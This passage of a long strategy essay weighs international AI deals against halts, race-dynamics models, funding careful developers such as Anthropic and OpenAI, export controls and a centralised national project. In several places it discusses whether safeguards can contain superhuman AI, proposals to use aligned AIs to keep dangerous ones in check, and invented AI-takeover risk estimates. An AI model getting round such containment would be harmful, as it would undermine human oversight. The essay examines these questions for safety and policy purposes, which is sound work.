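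Rodriguez and Cox report a risk of catastrophe of about 15% even if Plan A goes ahead. If that figure replaced Greenblatt's 7% in the table, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would cut total risk by 0.60 percentage points instead of 0.68, so the case for a deal hardly depends on which estimate is right.

### Why not simply stop?

Critics who think alignment is much harder prefer Plan S. Its simple rule is that nobody trains a new AI system until there is a very strong consensus that it's a good idea. Plan A instead requires regulators to keep judging which steps are safe while companies wait to take them. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* cites researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who compared four possible futures and favoured building an "off switch" and then halting. According to the paper's interpretation of their report, this approach depends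 on the fewest conditions.

The AI Futures Project takes Plan S seriously. The version it likes best would halt progress for at least three to five years, then let it resume much more slowly than in Plan A. Eli Lifland, a co-author, considers this a big improvement on Plans B, C and D but still prefers Plan A, mainly because he thinks a deal has a roughly 35–40% chance of dissolving or becoming badly impaired within five years, an estimate he describes as very uncertain.

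If a deal broke down after three years, researchers under Plan A would have had help from improving AI systems throughout, while researchers under Plan S would have gained time but much less useful work. Lifland agrees that a halt is harder to get wrong at first, and that regulators following Plan A could misjudge a system and let progress go too fast. He thinks Plan S might be the better choice if deals were very unlikely to break down.

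The table illustrates the disagreement with invented takeover risks for each plan, first if the deal holds and then if it breaks down. It assumes that both deals are equally likely to break down.

| Assumption | Plan A: holds / breaks down | Plan S: holds / breaks down | Plan S is safer if the chance of breakdown is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% / 40% | 5% / 50% | Below 33% |
| Expert-level AI is already hard to contain | 30% / 40% | 5% / 50% | Below 71% |
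| Spare chips make a breakdown of Plan A worse | 10% / 60% | 5% / 50% | Anything |
| The halt also destroys the chip industry | 10% / 40% | 5% / 25% | Anything |

In the starting case, Lifland's estimate of 35–40% narrowly favours Plan A. He also guesses that a halt is more likely to break down, since better AI could provide technologies that stabilise a deal, but he isn't confident because AI progress could also destabilise one. If the chance of a breakdown were 30% for Plan A and 45% for Plan S, the overall risks would be 19% and about 25%.

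Some critics doubt that the safeguards could contain AI systems that outperform top experts at everything. Dozens of companies would have to apply them well for years, and one failure might be enough to cause a disaster. The critics also doubt that such systems would speed up the hardest parts of alignment research. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by Zvi, thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He still thinks Plan A is worth trying because it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to Plan S.

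Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains the third row. Under Plan A, the world would keep building data centres while holding AI progress back. If the deal collapsed, developers could use all that computing power at once, and AI might improve far faster than it would have without a deal. The added risk depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a deal. If that race had a 99% chance of causing extinction, a faster one couldn't be much worse. If the chance was only 10% because a shortage of computing power would have kept progress slow, the extra computing power could raise it dramatically.

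The AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can disable the other's AI chips. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and the chips would stop working unless China kept sending a coded message. China would likewise put data centres where the United States could strike them. This would weaken each side's incentive to break the deal, but only if neither found a way around the arrangement. It would also be hard to explain to voters. Zvi quotes a critic who can't imagine Canadians accepting thousands of Chinese data centres put in their country because the United States could easily strike it.

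### Making a halt harder to reverse

Countries could also address the risk of breakdown by removing the means of racing. One reader of *AI 2040* proposed that a halt include destroying many existing chips, the most advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them, and dispersing the teams who know how to build them. If the deal failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced systems again. Diplomats could use those years to negotiate another deal. In the table, this lowers the risk after a breakdown and makes Plan S the safer choice whatever the chance of breakdown.

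Governments may also be better at controlling factories than ideas. The same reader imagined an Indian company whose new training method makes its model slightly smarter. An American regulator with 200 staff hears about it while also handling complaints about biased models and environmental harm from an ocean data centre. By the time the regulator acts, several other companies have probably copied the method, and the president has to decide whether a small rise in a technical warning score justifies a diplomatic crisis. The reader doubts that this kind of regulation could slow research by more than a factor of two.

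The AI Futures Project replied that destroying the chip industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but that secret projects would become a bigger threat. A hidden project with 100,000 chips might win outright if there were no data centres elsewhere, though it would have little strategic value in a world full of them. The reader answered that chips wear out after about five years and that spies would probably find the project. The reader added that its owners would lack the robots and factories needed to turn a smarter AI into military power, which would be available under Plan A.

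One less drastic version would heavily restrict the supply of chips while letting research on algorithms continue. A supporter thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Others would use the time to enhance human intelligence, but the AI Futures Project doubts that this could substantially raise the whole population's intelligence in less than about 40 years.

Long halts need much more durable deals than Lifland expects. If a deal had a 37.5% chance of failing in every five-year period, it would have only about a 10% chance of lasting 25 years. The failure rate may fall with time, though. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites a 48% chance that the Plan A deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. Combined with Lifland's 37.5% for the first five years, this implies that a deal that survives those years has only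 about a 17% chance of failing in the next five. If that lower rate continued, the deal would have about a 30% chance of lasting 25 years.

The most detailed treaty proposals would control chips, large training runs and research, and would let members disrupt forbidden projects elsewhere. Their supporters accept that this would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. To discourage withdrawal, *Article XV* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty would require a departing country to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. The other members could still act against that country if they had credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence.

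Enforcing a treaty would probably work against a small country that left it. If the United States or China left, the remaining members would have to force a nuclear power to surrender its most valuable technology, and they might well decide not to. Physical measures taken at the start, such as destroying chip factories, would be more reliable because they don't depend on anyone's willingness to enforce the treaty later. But for the same reason, governments would find them harder to accept.

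### The politics in 2026

The main political objection to Plan A is that the United States and China want incompatible things. Alexander explains that China has a reason to sign because it is losing the race, and the deal would enforce a tie. But Friedman argues that Washington would probably refuse a tie, because Chinese companies would gain access to American algorithms and time to catch up. A deal that kept the United States clearly ahead would look to Beijing like an attempt to contain China. Inspections can show whether each side is complying with a deal, but they can't settle this disagreement over its terms.

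Washington might accept a tie, but only if both countries feared AI itself, as in Carlsmith's example of two countries that both do better by holding back. An American president who mainly feared Chinese AI would have more reason to choose sabotage. Another reader of the scenario expects politicians to see AI and China as separate problems, and thinks a government frightened by superintelligence would sooner take over the AI companies. A takeover would also be easier to explain than a treaty in an election where both candidates were competing to look tough on AI.

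Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likened Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and self-interest. Many people also reject the plan's premise that superintelligence is coming soon. Zvi considers this the strongest objection and agrees that anyone who holds it should oppose the plan. Political will therefore depends partly on forecasts of AI progress, which advocates can do little to change.

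Smaller forms of cooperation need less agreement. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he presents as modest and pragmatic but vital. Unofficial contacts are already well established. Tsinghua University's CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019. Such contacts probably add little to the chance of Plan A in any one year, but they could matter a great deal in a crisis, when officials would need people they already know on the other side.

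Company leaders moved faster than governments in 2026. If they meant what they said in September about slowing down, the most likely effect is to shift probability from Plan D to Plan C. Each percentage point shifted this way is worth less than one shifted to an international deal, but may be much easier to get. Plan C also requires the leading company to have a lead it can give up by slowing down, which the first table doesn't show. *AI 2040* doesn't expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone.

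Plan A's supporters have also turned to domestic policy. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo now favours regulating AI at home first. Timewell reports that Kokotajlo's team has published tentative proposals for doing so. Domestic rules wouldn't require China's agreement, and they could create the inspectors and reporting systems that a later treaty would need. Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism* describes one candidate, a proposal that companies report to the government how much of their AI research they have automated. The proposal comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

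Reporting would help a government see a runaway loop coming, but it wouldn't slow one down. Zvi discusses a proposal by Boaz Barak of OpenAI to use well-aligned AI systems to keep more dangerous ones in check. It would work only if something limited the pace of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to impose a limit. A national law could limit American companies, but only while the United States was willing to give up its lead. If China were six months behind, the law could gain about six months before the United States had to reach a deal, accept second place or speed up again.

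## Does it help to put a more careful developer in front?

Where no government limits the pace of AI, the danger depends partly on which company builds advanced AI first and how careful it is. Some funders and researchers support the developer they consider most careful, while others try to make a leading developer more careful. One formula covers both approaches. If qᵢ is the chance that developer i builds advanced AI first, and rᵢ is the chance of catastrophe if it does, then:

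Total risk = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₙrₙ

The table gives an example with three developers (the numbers are invented).

| Developer | Chance of being first | Risk if first | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20% | 10% | 2 points |
| Average | 50% | 20% | 10 points |
| Reckless | 30% | 30% | 9 points |

The total risk is 21%. Moving 5 points of the chance of being first from the average developer to the careful one cuts the total by 0.5 points. The cut would be 1 point if those 5 points came from the reckless developer, and zero if they came from an equally careful one. But helping one competitor can make the others hurry. If the added competition raises every developer's risk by 0.5 points, the total returns to 21%.

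Cutting the average developer's own risk from 20% to 19% would also lower the total risk by 0.5 points. So a little influence over a likely winner can reduce risk as much as a large change in who wins, if the influence lasts until that developer has advanced AI.

The formula assumes that only the first developer can cause a catastrophe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) also considers the case where every developer can cause one independently. The total risk in the example would then be about 50%, whoever came first, and a fourth developer with a 10% risk would raise it to about 55%. Being first would help only if the careful developer used its position to protect people from the others or slow them down.

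### How a race lowers safety

The risk a developer poses also depends on how hard it is racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an influential model of this. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a safety of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

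Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth es more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εes/μ. The cost is extra risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n with n evenly matched teams. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

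s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is lower

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, both teams choose a safety of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80% of races end in disaster, because each team is less likely to win without reducing safety and so has less to lose by taking that risk.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know more. The table shows the results for a race with μ = 2, where differences in capability matter more, so teams gain less by cutting safety.

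| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no capabilities are known | If each team knows only its own | If all teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

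When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.8 leaves a 20% risk, and a lead of 0.5 leaves a 50% risk. Helping the second team catch up, but not overtake, therefore makes the leader more dangerous. This is a problem for anyone who backs a careful developer that is slightly behind. However, the model has no careful developers in the usual sense, because all the teams want the same things and differ only in capability.

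The result that knowledge increases risk holds only under some conditions. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) describe how rivals who learn that they are far apart can relax, while those who learn that they are close may cut corners. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead makes victory very likely.

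### Helping one competitor

Jensen and colleagues model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In their model, a large enough subsidy for one developer's computing power can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy, however, can increase the risk.

Whether a funder should subsidise the more careful developer depends on how much more careful it is. In the model, a careful developer believes safety is expensive to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising a much more careful developer is better than subsidising its rival. Subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful often lowers safety.

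Sometimes it's even better to subsidise the less careful developer. Suppose one company fears a disaster more than its rival does. Subsidising the careful company may lead the rival to cut corners to keep up. A subsidised rival feels less pressure and can put more into safety, while the careful company won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving many numerical cases, so they haven't been proven in general. The developers in their model also value safety only because a disaster would harm them or spoil their winnings. A company that cared about safety for its own sake might behave better.

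The simple formula's result also depends heavily on this difference in care. If the careful developer's risk were 18% instead of 10%, a funder would have to shift 25 percentage points of the chance of being in front from the average developer to the careful one, rather than 5, to lower total risk by 0.5 points.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how the number of competitors affects the race. When a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect advanced AI to do them more harm than good. For example, suppose success is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, a disaster is worth −2 to everyone, and the risk of disaster is 40% whoever wins. The winner's expected value is −0.2, but a firm that drops out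 while others continue has an expected value of −0.8, so it still has reason to try to win.

The effect of extra money also depends on the critical number. Giving every firm more resources always brings advanced AI closer, but when there are few firms, it can also make the AI safer. A funder should therefore be more willing to strengthen an existing careful company than to start another in a crowded market. A new company could still help if it were convincingly cautious. When one firm credibly commits to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work.

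If one company slows down, its rivals might not slow down much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal companies that each put half of their computing power into capability research and together run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one company cuts that share to almost nothing, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule that held all three to the same low share would reduce the risk to 6%. Rivals could respond to a small cut by speeding up if the prize for winning were small compared with what every surviving company keeps.

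In this example, the company that holds back gives up most of its chance of winning. It can set an example or stay in front, but it needs a large lead or an agreement with its rivals to do both.

Experiments and other models give some support to the idea that caution spreads. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were much more likely to choose an unsafe option if their rival had just done so. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that the advantage of being first can make companies release AI too early, but that companies sometimes wait to learn from a rival's experience.

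Timing could matter as well. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two equally advanced firms while safety research advances steadily. Both firms pause if their systems are only a little ahead of what researchers can make safe, but race if the systems are too far ahead.

### The OpenAI board seat

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), the case for the grant depended mainly on the partnership that came with it. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, careful analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

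Open Philanthropy thought the organisations at the frontier would be essential for making safety research possible and respectable. It expected that if advanced AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. That was a good prediction, and it explains why Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was so much larger than its earlier AI grants, but it doesn't show that the partnership would make OpenAI safer.

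The grant may have sped OpenAI up, though probably not by much. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, someone who had reviewed messages from the time and spoken to Karnofsky was effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without it. OpenAI would probably have looked for investors and created its for-profit company sooner, or its other donors would have given more.

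Another commenter compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. On those figures, increasing the budget from $100 million to $130 million would raise the chance of at least one breakthrough from 63% to 73%. The first commenter replied that investors also pay for a good story and smaller successes, so OpenAI did not need a breakthrough to survive.

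The board seat's effect is even harder to judge. The same defender of the grant said that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that a single director's effect is difficult to establish. Karnofsky later left the board because of a potential conflict of interest and supported Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, as his replacement. In November 2023, the board dismissed Altman without warning. He returned within days. According to *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle*, Toner and the other director associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, were no longer on the board.

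The directors had the formal power to remove the chief executive, but could not make his removal last. A critic in *Sam Altman Open AI Discussion Thread* argues that the movement gave Altman money and credibility without good reason to trust him, and then mostly avoided criticising him. If so, the grant may have made its supporters somewhat less independent. Others still defend the grant and think the mistake was failing to protect the board seat.

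OpenAI's non-profit still formally controls the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the non-profit's board remained the highest decision-making body when OpenAI agreed to become a public benefit corporation in October 2025. But Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that most of the non-profit's directors also sit on the company's board, which worries watchdog groups because the non-profit is supposed to hold the company to its mission.

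By the formula, a lasting 1-point cut in OpenAI's risk would have lowered total risk by 0.3 points if OpenAI had a 30% chance of being first. The seat was lost before OpenAI had advanced AI, so the grant reduced risk only if it left habits, rules or staff that still make OpenAI more careful. There is little public evidence that it did.

### The case for backing Anthropic

Dario Amodei was a researcher at OpenAI and an adviser to Open Philanthropy when OpenAI received the grant. In 2021 he, his sister Daniela and several colleagues founded Anthropic. People who backed it as founders, employees or investors were adding a new developer that they hoped would be more careful from the start, whereas the grant was meant to make an existing developer more careful.

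Karnofsky's playbook includes supporting AI companies that are moderately competitive and much more concerned about alignment than their peers. He thinks such a company could earn money for safety research and give safety-minded people experience and credibility. It could also work out good practices for others to copy, since companies find it easier to adopt something that already works. With a lead of several months, it could use AI systems to do a huge amount of alignment research before its rivals caught up.

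Karnofsky calls this the trickiest intervention on his list and the one with the most potential for harm. Until AI is dangerous enough to destroy humanity, a company can nearly always argue that it must move fast now to remain relevant later. He knows of no failsafe way to judge whether its leaders will stop when they should. He discloses a conflict of interest: he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owns significant shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

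He replies to the objection that joining a race makes you part of the problem by saying that most people developing AI don't worry about extinction and would carry on anyway. He also thinks a careful company can avoid speeding up the race much if it never releases anything more advanced than its rivals already have. But a company that does this can't also be the public leader. It would have to keep its lead private and still earn enough to pay for the next model.

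The first part of *Have we already lost?*, posted in April 2026 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, describes how this thinking became part of a wider plan in 2024. The plan was to buy time, use moderately powerful AI systems for research, and turn their work into technical and political solutions. Its supporters invested heavily in Anthropic because it would give them a place to do research, pioneer safety commitments, and provide a "seat at the table". They wanted to buy time through such commitments or, less ideally, by winning the race by many months. A reader objected that this was the plan of one group of organisations, not the whole field.

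The most important commitments were responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to stop developing more powerful models if tests show dangers it can't yet handle. Anthropic pioneered them with the evaluation group METR, and other companies followed. This is the best evidence that a careful developer can set standards. But the second part of *Have we already lost?*, whose author had helped propose such policies, reports that most later ones were weaker. Many don't mention withdrawing a model, and Anthropic has since made its own policy much less strict. The post concludes that voluntary promises by individual companies are unlikely to hold.

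Anthropic's influence on policy is also mixed. Rival chief executives quickly backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, and on 29 September 2026, as Gan describes, six companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Anthropic's supporters had hoped such measures would spread. However, the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not address how fast companies may develop AI. Anthropic's influence also depends on who is in government. Earlier in 2026, the US administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which *Have we already lost?* calls a failed negotiating tactic.

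### The case against

Critics say that Anthropic sped up the race. In the opening example, removing the careful developer and sharing its 20% chance proportionally among the others would raise total risk from 21% to about 23.8%. Creating that developer is therefore worthwhile only if it raises everyone's risk by less than about 2.8 points. In Gan's model, adding a third company to two equally careful ones raises the risk from 53% to 75%, and adding a fourth raises it to 81%. These figures assume very high danger, and a more careful third company would do less harm, but they suggest that the effect on competition could easily outweigh the benefit of greater care.

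This comparison depends on what Anthropic's founders and investors would have done otherwise. If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it both faster and more careful. OpenAI might then have had a longer lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead favors more safety, but OpenAI's leaders would have had to use it that way. Investors are easier to replace than founders. A safety-minded investor's money could matter a lot to a new company that few others would fund, but much less once the company is a commercial success.

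The other complaint is that Anthropic has drawn talent away from independent work. *Have we already lost?* estimates that Anthropic employed more AI safety talent, weighted by skill, than any other organisation in 2024, and more than all others combined by 2026. The post also says that the community no longer exists independently. Several readers thought this was exaggerated and pointed to many other organisations and to work on policy and public opinion, though one found the claim plausible for technical research.

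We would expect this concentration if the plan were working, because a careful company needs good people to stay in front. It becomes a problem if the company is wrong about something important, since fewer people outside have the skill and standing to object. Money and status could also make its employees slower to notice mistakes. The post still counts Anthropic's improved chance of taking and keeping a lead as a reason for hope, so even Anthropic's critics don't necessarily want it to fail.

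### Working inside a frontier developer

A safety researcher deciding where to work can use the formula too. Work that only one developer uses reduces overall risk in proportion to that developer's chance of being first. At a developer with a 25% chance, a researcher would have to cut its risk by 0.4 points to do as much good as an outsider whose published work cut every developer's risk by 0.1 points. An insider whose results other companies adopt also reduces risk at those companies.

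Working inside a frontier AI company makes some research much easier. Readers of *Have we already lost?* pointed out that many worrying behaviours don't appear in small models, so people without access to a frontier model may be unable to study them. Companies also publish some results late or not at all, so an outsider can spend months on a problem that a company has already solved. In policy work, these advantages are smaller and independence is more valuable.

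A researcher may sometimes do more for safety at a careless developer than at the most careful one. The careful developer may already have enough people for its most useful projects, while the careless one may have easy improvements that nobody has tried. This is the reasoning behind the small team in Greenblatt's Plan D, though a careless company might ignore the team's advice. Before joining, a researcher could ask whether anyone on the team has ever delayed a release.

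Someone who works on capabilities at a careful company mainly changes which developer is likely to build advanced AI first. In the opening example, shifting one percentage point of that chance from the average developer to the careful one lowers total risk by only 0.1 points, and few individuals could shift that much. A 0.1-point rise in every developer's risk would cancel the benefit. Capability work is therefore much harder to justify on safety grounds than safety work at the same company, unless the company is far more careful than its rivals.

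### Evidence that influence worked

When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI, it listed questions for judging the grant, including whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did. It planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years. A change at OpenAI would show that the partnership had made a difference only if OpenAI would not have made the same change without it. If OpenAI hired more safety staff, for instance, the reason might be customers' demand for reliable products.

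A decision that cost the company money would be better evidence. Suppose a company's tests find a danger, and its own policy leads it to delay a profitable model for three months while a rival releases a similar one. If documents from the time show that the policy or a particular director made the difference, somebody's influence clearly worked. The evidence would be even stronger if the chief executive had opposed the delay and been overruled, because OpenAI's board lost that kind of conflict with its chief executive in 2023.

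If a careful company sets standards, its rivals would adopt its rules and keep them even when they become burdensome. The record of scaling policies so far counts against this. The White House accord offers a new test. Outsiders could see whether any of the six companies holds back a model after its auditor objects, although the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results.

Anthropic's call for a slowdown can also be tested. If Anthropic devotes less computing power to capability research and its rivals then do the same, that would support the hope that caution spreads. If they use the opportunity to overtake it, backing a careful developer would look much less useful without a binding rule. There are too few frontier companies for a statistical comparison, so funders and employees would learn most by writing down what they expect to change, and by when, before they commit their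 money or careers.

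## Is one national lead, one joint project or many developers safer?

A country that leads in AI, like a leading company, can use its lead to slow down and work on safety. If it keeps going at full speed until it has advanced AI, the lead will have done little to prevent misalignment. How long it can slow down depends on how long a rival would then need to catch up, which may be much longer than the gap between them today.

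Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower six months behind the leader. The follower does some research of its own, but at first 81% of its progress comes from learning what the leader has already found. This learning closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts, the follower soon has less to learn, so it needs 12 months to catch up. Gan took the six-month and 12-month figures from the AI Futures Project and calculated the 81% from them, so the model isn't independent evidence that China would need a year.

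ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, uses other evidence to reach a similar conclusion in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the American lead. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which past trends suggest should put them 13 months ahead. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, seems to cut that lead by about half. Evidence on this is scarce, though, and Anthropic and OpenAI now hide more of their models' reasoning to prevent distillation.

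The leader also has to use its lead at the right time. In Gan's model, a monthly ceiling on risk makes the leader's own systems safer but raises the risk to the world, because most of the delay comes late, when the follower can catch up and build highly capable systems of its own.

### Widening the lead

Amodei wants the United States and its allies to get further ahead of China and use the lead to be careful. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he worried that if the two countries were level at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening its limits on chip exports and stopping distillation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries.

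In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for using the lead to slow AI development. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He now wants companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and their governments to seek a wider agreement with authoritarian governments.

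A lead would also reduce the danger that an authoritarian government could use the best AI for repression or conquest. This danger is unrelated to misalignment, and a lead would reduce it even if the leader never slowed down.

Export controls cost governments little money, although chipmakers lose sales. Promoting the controls mostly takes political influence, which advocates could otherwise use to press for domestic safety rules or talks with China. The controls seem to have widened the gap in computing power. Feith (2026) told the US Senate that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times more powerful than the best from Huawei, its Chinese rival. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as saying that money was never his problem, but bans on chip shipments were. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing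 power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the controls are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. DeepSeek became very good at doing more with fewer chips. But American companies can copy its methods and run them on far more chips, so DeepSeek's progress probably hasn't cancelled their advantage.

A more serious problem is that the leader may never slow down. When reporters asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). Suppose, using invented numbers, that export controls add six months to the lead and that each month spent on safety cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, but that the controls also make China race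 harder, which adds 2 points to that risk. If we count only the risk from misalignment, the controls are worthwhile only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the leader will spend the extra months on safety.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first, and advises the United States not to provoke it. Anthropic cites China's heavy spending on AI and chips as evidence that China aims to lead in AI. Both could be right, since a government can want the strongest AI industry without wanting superintelligence as soon as possible.

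The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* complains that Amodei is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It draws on a two-country model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to overtake it. According to the newspaper, this outcome ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't end it. If so, sharing evidence of dangerous AI behaviour with Beijing could matter more than another round of chip controls. But controls could still slow the sprint, giving the leader more time to work on safety.

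### What slowing down would cost

Many people in Washington think it is too risky for the United States to slow down. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts."

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. It could match the Chinese company's speed with less than a third of its own computing power and use much of the rest for safety. Estimates of the national advantage range from nine to 16 times, partly because they count different things, but even the lowest leaves a lot of computing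 power for safety.

Slowing down might not delay progress much either. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and Parrack thinks a steadier pace could avoid some of these setbacks.

How much of its lead the United States would lose also depends on how it slows down. ChinaTalk's analysis concludes that limiting companies' computing power, or their use of AI to automate research, would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If companies instead held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. But a release delay doesn't slow progress inside the companies, so it gives alignment researchers little extra time before the first dangerous system exists.

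All this depends on the leader keeping its secrets. China could quickly erase most of the lead by stealing a finished model, and Parrack says American companies are not on track to protect their models against a determined state. Better security may therefore add more usable lead time than faster research would.

### One project

A country can't easily use its lead to slow down if its own companies are racing one another. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and seven months ahead of China. If it slows down alone, it has about two months before the other American company passes it. A single American project could use all seven months of the lead over China.

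Merging would also pool computing power. Parrack's figures imply that research speed rises with roughly the square root of computing power. The American speed advantage between individual companies is 1.9 to one. It would rise to about three to one if each country pooled all its computing power, and fall below 1.9 to one if only China did.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how to make a US government project safer, without taking a position on whether there should be one. Under the paper's proposals, Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or forbid new training runs. At each checkpoint, staff would have to make a positive case that the next stage was safe. Both senior leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe. The channel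 for warnings would be modelled on CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

These rules would have to hold even though governments are most likely to start such a project in order to win. In 2024 a US congressional commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants leaders to remain able to abandon the race if alignment looks too hard. Abandoning it would be difficult for officials who had spent several years and a great deal of public money on the project. If they couldn't stop, merging the companies would not have made anyone more careful.

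The other danger is concentrated power. A single project would place the best AI in the country, and perhaps the world, under a few officials. In the 80,000 Hours interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce, Kokotajlo points out that a president can't easily use nuclear weapons to win a domestic political struggle, but superintelligence would be very effective for that. Competing companies can at least expose one another's abuses, and a government that relies on several suppliers would find it harder to make them all follow an unlawful order. Amodei has similar worries and thinks neither governments nor companies will be safe to trust with such systems unchecked.

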